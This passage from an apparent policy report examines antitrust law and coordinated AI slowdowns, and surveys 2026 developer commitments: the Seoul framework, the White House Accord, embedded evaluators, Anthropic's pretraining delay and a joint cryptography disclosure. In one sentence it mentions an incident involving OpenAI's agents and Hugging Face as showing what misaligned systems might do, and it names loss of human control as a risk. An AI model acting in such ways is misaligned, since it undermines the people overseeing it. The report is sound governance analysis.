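| Sharing safety findings | Low | Developers can leave out prices, costs and release plans |
| Common tests | Low if voluntary | The risk rises if developers must hold back models that fail |
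| Joint pause after a dangerous discovery | High | It limits output, though only for a specific danger |
| Standing limit on speed | Very high | It limits output whether or not anyone has found a danger |
| Agreement on who may train what | Highest | It divides the market between competitors |

Fear of lawsuits seems to discourage even the safest forms of cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Meserole said its members had been cautious about discussing distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. They had discussed how to identify it but not how to counter it. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 joint tests to released models because they feared attention from regulators.

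The best-developed plan for a joint pause is a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger.

Felstead compares the legal risk of several ways to pause. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement. If they all sign a pact, a judge might condemn it outright. An intermediate option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells everyone when to pause. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.

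Rivals will trust a pause only if it includes firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that there was an agreement.

### How developers could get permission

The developers could ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, which would give its view of a specific plan. But Just Security points out that this often takes months, and that a federal agency's approval doesn't protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law. General guidance wouldn't protect them from those either. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they asked for public comments on new ones. In its reply, the International Center for Law & Economics gave AI safety testing as an example of useful work that unclear law may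 prevent.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to assess qualifying joint research projects under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual harm rather than triple that amount. Felstead thinks well-designed joint safety research could qualify. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would help developers study a dangerous model together but not agree to stop building it.

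*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues that AI researchers could also use a professional body to adopt ethical rules against building unsafe AI, as doctors and lawyers do for their own work. Judges might then apply the rule of reason if the rules didn't directly affect prices or output. The argument is tentative, and a rule that forbade training a profitable model would probably affect output.

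Congress could also create an exemption, as it did in 2015 when it allowed companies to share information about cybersecurity threats. That law came 20 months after the antitrust agencies had tried to solve the same problem with guidance, and a rapid transition could be over in less time.

In July 2026, two U.S. senators, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, introduced a similar bill for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It covers six kinds of risk, including the theft of models by countries such as China, help with building weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself dangerously. The bill would let companies share information about these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI, provided they first told the Justice Department what the risk was and what they planned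 to do.

If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the danger overall. An article in Just Security argues that these conditions make abuse very unlikely, but its authors helped to shape the bill. Senators also tried to include a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

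An American exemption would not protect developers from European law. The European Commission doesn't appear to have said in 2026 how it would treat an agreed slowdown. Developers could ask it for informal guidance on a new question like this one, but judges in EU countries would not have to follow that guidance.

The safest solution is for a government to set the limit, because a company that obeys a binding law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Even a state government could do this. In 1943, the Supreme Court let California keep raisins off the market to keep their price up, because the state had imposed the scheme. The California bill of December 2026, which would cap research computing power, could rely on the same principle. Developers may also campaign together for such a law. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled that companies can jointly lobby for a law even if their aim is to hurt a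 competitor.

### What American officials have said

The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an exemption. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one that would permit a coordinated slowdown, and the administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat" is business slang for anything that protects a company from competitors.

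Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In August, he had described competition between model developers as healthy and pointed to their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A regulator who judges competition by the number of releases will probably see an agreement to delay them as harmful.

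Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One feared that if judges began weighing safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh other social goals too. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room to cooperate on safety than this debate implies. He is probably right about shared research and tests, but a limit on the speed of development is much harder to fit into existing law.

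The companies disagree about how much they need permission. Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least make those talks legally possible. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### Would a slowdown be a cartel?

Suppose three AI companies each have revenue of 100 a year and spend 60 of it on research. None gains customers, because the others always keep up. If all three agree to spend only 30, each makes 30 more in profit, and their customers get worse models next year than they would have without the deal. The companies would benefit from this deal even if AI posed no danger.

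People with very different politics suspect that this is the real motive. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to make regulation serve the companies it is supposed to control. The investor Marc Andreessen similarly argued in 2023 that AI executives wanted rules that would protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing as critics of monopoly in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

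Sacks's test is too simple. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, so a sincere company might refuse to go first. Higher profits don't prove bad faith either, because a pact that prevented a catastrophe would also be good for business. But Gan's common rule sets the pace that is best for the companies and ignores what customers would lose by waiting, so even companies that honestly feared a catastrophe might choose a slower pace than the public would.

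It is more useful to look at the terms of an agreement and ask which ones only a cartel would want.

| Term | What a cartel would want | What a safety agreement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Less supply and higher prices | Free competition, unless a model is dangerous |
| Shared information | Prices, costs and customers | Incidents, test results and proof of compliance |
| Safety spending | A maximum, so that nobody has to spend more | A minimum |
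| Newcomers | Expensive rules for everyone | Rules for developers whose models could be dangerous |
| Money and chips saved | Extra profit | More safety research |
| Duration | No end | Regular review, and an end once the danger has passed |

The carmakers Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen group agreed not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, and spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers that adopt a common safety standard could similarly agree not to exceed it.

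Safety rules can also keep out newcomers. In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that a fire safety association was about to approve plastic ones. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1988. A safety agreement for AI would also have to bind newcomers eventually, since a new company could be as reckless as an old one, but a cartel would want the rules to apply before a newcomer had built anything dangerous.

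Inspections and penalties don't help distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel, because a cartel needs them just as much. Judges who treated these measures as signs of guilt would mostly discourage the agreements that were likely to work.

The Schiff–Banks bill does fairly well on this test, but it has some gaps. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a joint delay but wouldn't need its approval, and the public would not see the notice. The bill sets no time limit and doesn't require companies to put what they save toward safety. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, promises that price-fixing and dividing up markets will stay illegal. But in the bill itself, the sentence that says so mentions only information sharing, not agreements to delay. A deal to divide the market would probably still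 fail the requirement to act almost entirely for safety, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending that sentence to cover joint delays.

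## What have the leading developers done so far?

No group of AI developers has yet announced a joint delay of the kind the Schiff–Banks bill would allow. Developers have made many statements, restrained themselves individually in small ways, and signed a few voluntary commitments together. Statements require almost no sacrifice from a company, while individual restraint requires more but leaves rivals free to carry on.

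### Promises made between 2018 and 2024

OpenAI made the most generous early promise. Its 2018 charter said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. According to the text in ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

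This promise bound only OpenAI, which would also decide when it applied. By 2026 the condition for it no longer looked remote, since Amodei had written that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. But in April 2026, OpenAI published new principles. Altman (2026) introduced them in *Our principles* with a warning that a good outcome from AI was not guaranteed, and Euronews (2026) found no mention in them of stepping aside for a rival. The omission doesn't formally cancel the charter, but no competitor could now count on OpenAI's help. Similarly, OpenAI kept its cap on investors' returns only as long as the cap was unlikely to cost much.

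In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and develop good practices. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum still gives competitors a regular place to exchange warnings, but its members have never given it authority over what they train or how fast.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came closer to a joint agreement on when to stop. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework with thresholds above which they considered a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. About a dozen companies published a framework. But each chose its own thresholds, so a company could keep its promise by setting them high, and it could also change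 them later.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and promised not to train more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready. It withdrew that promise when it rewrote the framework in early 2026. According to Futurism, Anthropic reasoned that nothing bound its competitors to the same rules, and that if it stopped while they went on, its safety research would soon be out of date because it would be studying weaker models.

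That is a reasonable argument, and it matches what the race models predict. A developer that stops alone loses more as the race gets closer, so its promise to stop is least reliable when it matters most. Signing more promises of the same kind doesn't solve this. In a July 2026 account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic noted that the frameworks it had joined overlapped considerably in what they required.

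### The summer of 2026

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the world would have the option later. The list of 1,171 employees who signed it was unusual because it included Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, Pachocki and the chief research officer Mark Chen from OpenAI, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. The statement didn't commit any of them to slow down.

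John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government got involved.

The heads of the three leading developers also published plans for regulation that summer. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release, and a single American-led body to set standards and restrict access to dangerous models. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), the three disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as aviation regulators can ground a plane.

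Testing before release would help protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the race. A company can use a model to speed up its own research for months without releasing it.

### 12 September and the talks behind it

In his first pacing essay, Amodei turned a general wish into a plan. He said he wrote it because AI was now speeding up its own development, and because the recent incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had shown what misaligned systems might do. An Anthropic researcher had also just resigned and publicly warned about the threat to humanity.

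The plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
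3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Within the third step, Amodei thought the easiest international agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. ABC News reports that he thought it would be harder to get rival powers to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. Even so, he argued that a country would give up relatively little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

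According to Berkowitz, other company leaders responded within hours after Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. in New York. At 11 a.m., Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m., Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of them said how much of a slowdown would be enough, and Berkowitz doubted that they would agree on it.

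Musk and Hassabis offered only support. Altman offered slightly more, saying OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators. In an interview released the same day, he also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November and raised a record $81 billion. A company can postpone a share sale without slowing its research, so OpenAI's decision doesn't show that it was racing any less.

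The companies had already been talking privately. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane didn't think the three needed an antitrust waiver. That is plausible if they were discussing tests and incidents, but much less so if they were discussing a common pace of development. They have not announced any agreement on pace, and at the end of November OpenAI was still proposing that developers negotiate one.

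On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, and he called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Five days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Shelving the release was a real sacrifice, but a company in any industry might hold back a faulty product, so the decision is only weak evidence that OpenAI had adopted a slower pace.

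### The White House Accord

The broadest commitment of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business. Most sent their chief executives, but OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers did not sign.

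*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

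Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that these promises have no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. For now, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps displeasing an administration whose help it needs.

None of the promises concerns the speed of development. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed building more data centres that day, which would give developers more computing power to race with.

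The Accord may still make a speed limit easier to adopt later. Auditors who already know how a company keeps its records could check how it divides its computing power much sooner than new auditors could. Whether they can depends on how much access companies give them, which should become clearer after the January deadline.

### Evaluators move in

The promise to admit embedded evaluators is the best example so far of one developer copying another's restraint. Anthropic made the promise on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

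OpenAI's rules for the pilot cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could reduce the danger Karpf sees in evaluators who hope to work for the companies they judge. The rules also set out how to resolve disputes and when evaluators may publish. But OpenAI can change the rules, and evaluators still have no power to stop it from training a model.

OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting evaluators after only about two months. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time but doesn't have to fall behind, so it is harder to infer from this that OpenAI would copy a delay.

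### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

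Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This may matter more than the delay, because it takes experienced people away from capability research and adds them to alignment research, which is short-staffed. Its value depends on how long those employees stay in safety work.

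*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company wants its competitors to slow down too. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The announcement partly meets David Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for the government.

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. He and his colleagues think this slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

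The 14-day wait is much shorter, but Lifland expects it to achieve more if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the transition. The wait would then slow the company down with every new model, rather than once before a single training run, just when new models are becoming most useful for research. But Anthropic has committed only to an experiment, so most of this benefit is still hypothetical.

Amodei says a six-week delay can still matter a great deal to Anthropic, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic has a three-month lead, a six-week delay would halve it but might barely slow the frontier as a whole. Restraint can therefore set a company back significantly while doing the public little good, which is why Amodei wants a common rule.

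A comment by RogerDearnaley on StanislavKrym's post explains why a company that takes the danger seriously might still not stop unilaterally. Suppose Anthropic believes a rapid transition has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it, but only 60% if a rival does. If a rival would certainly lead once Anthropic stopped, then stopping would lower the chance of success by 20 percentage points, by Anthropic's own estimate.

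A short delay looks better on the same assumptions. Suppose Anthropic starts with a 50% chance of leading, and the delay reduces this to 45%. The overall chance of a good outcome falls from 70% to 69%. To make up for that, the extra safety work would need to raise the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic leads from 80% to a little over 82%. That seems achievable if the time is used well. But OpenAI and Google could make the same calculation with themselves as the careful company, and each would then have a reason to keep racing.

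### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Under their proposal, developers would agree on limits that change over time and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

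This goes further than the Seoul commitments in one way, because the same limits would apply to all developers, so a company couldn't choose a generous threshold for itself. But it is still only a proposal. OpenAI didn't promise to observe a limit if others refused, and Anthropic disputes the use of perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested.

Both companies now want limits that also apply to their rivals, and they accept that capability should not advance faster than safeguards. Amodei's second essay is more specific about law, while OpenAI's proposal gives companies more to do before a law exists. The companies could combine the two by adopting a provisional limit now and asking Congress to replace it with a law. They would first need to agree on numbers, and publishing proposals on the same day does not bring them close to that.

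### A joint statement on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI have coordinated on one dangerous capability. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both reported their findings to the US government, which advised them on what to disclose and when. On 5 December they issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the findings prompted a warning from the National Security Agency a few days before the statement.

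The companies are keeping their methods secret and have restricted access to the findings. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Each will move its own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

Outsiders will be able to judge whether the companies meet the new date, so this is more than a statement of shared concern. It is also much easier than slowing down together, because both companies have reason to keep a way to break common cryptography secret, even if neither trusts the other. A company that published one would endanger its own systems and customers, and would probably anger the government. It might gain prestige, but not a lead in AI.

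The companies defended their tests by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Opponents of pacing make much the same argument about AI in general. It is stronger for cryptography because people who learn of a weakness can switch to a system without it, whereas nobody has a safer replacement ready if AI systems become too capable to control.

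### What restraint has cost, and who can check it

The table sorts the record by who is committed and what an outsider could verify.

| Date | Action | Kind | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | One company's promise | Little, since OpenAI judges when it applies |
| 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Joint body | Its membership and publications |
| 2024 | Seoul commitments | Joint commitment, not legally binding | Whether a company has published a framework |
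| July 2026 | Employees' call for pacing tools | Statement | Who signed |
| 12 September | Company leaders' support for pacing | Statement | Nothing specific |
| From September | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company's own act | What the evaluators may publish |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Joint commitment, not legally binding | Whether companies meet the deadlines |
| 30 November | Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | One company's own acts | Dates and records, if evaluators see them |
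| 30 November | OpenAI's call for evolving limits | Statement | Nothing until developers agree on limits |
| 5 December | Joint handling of cryptographic weaknesses | Joint act | Whether both switch standards on time |

Developers have given up some secrecy, a few weeks of work on particular models and, in Anthropic's case, the labour of more than 100 capability researchers and engineers for a time. Investors don't seem to have thought this very expensive, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. Other news may have contributed, but a company's shares would normally fall if it had sacrificed much of its future revenue.

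These sacrifices are also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. To return to the earlier pace, Anthropic would have to stop this progress completely for six weeks in every twelve, but it has delayed only one part of its research for a single six-week period.

Even that delay is hard to verify. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. An embedded evaluator could confirm when the next training run starts, but would have much more trouble establishing when the run would have started without the delay. A fixed waiting period avoids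 this difficulty, because the evaluator only has to compare two dates in the company's records.

The leading developers have no shared limit on speed. Under the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord, each company may develop as fast as it likes unless it crosses a danger threshold it chose for itself. The easiest limit to share now might be Anthropic's 14-day wait, since other developers could adopt it without first agreeing on how to measure capability. As of early December, none appears to have done so.
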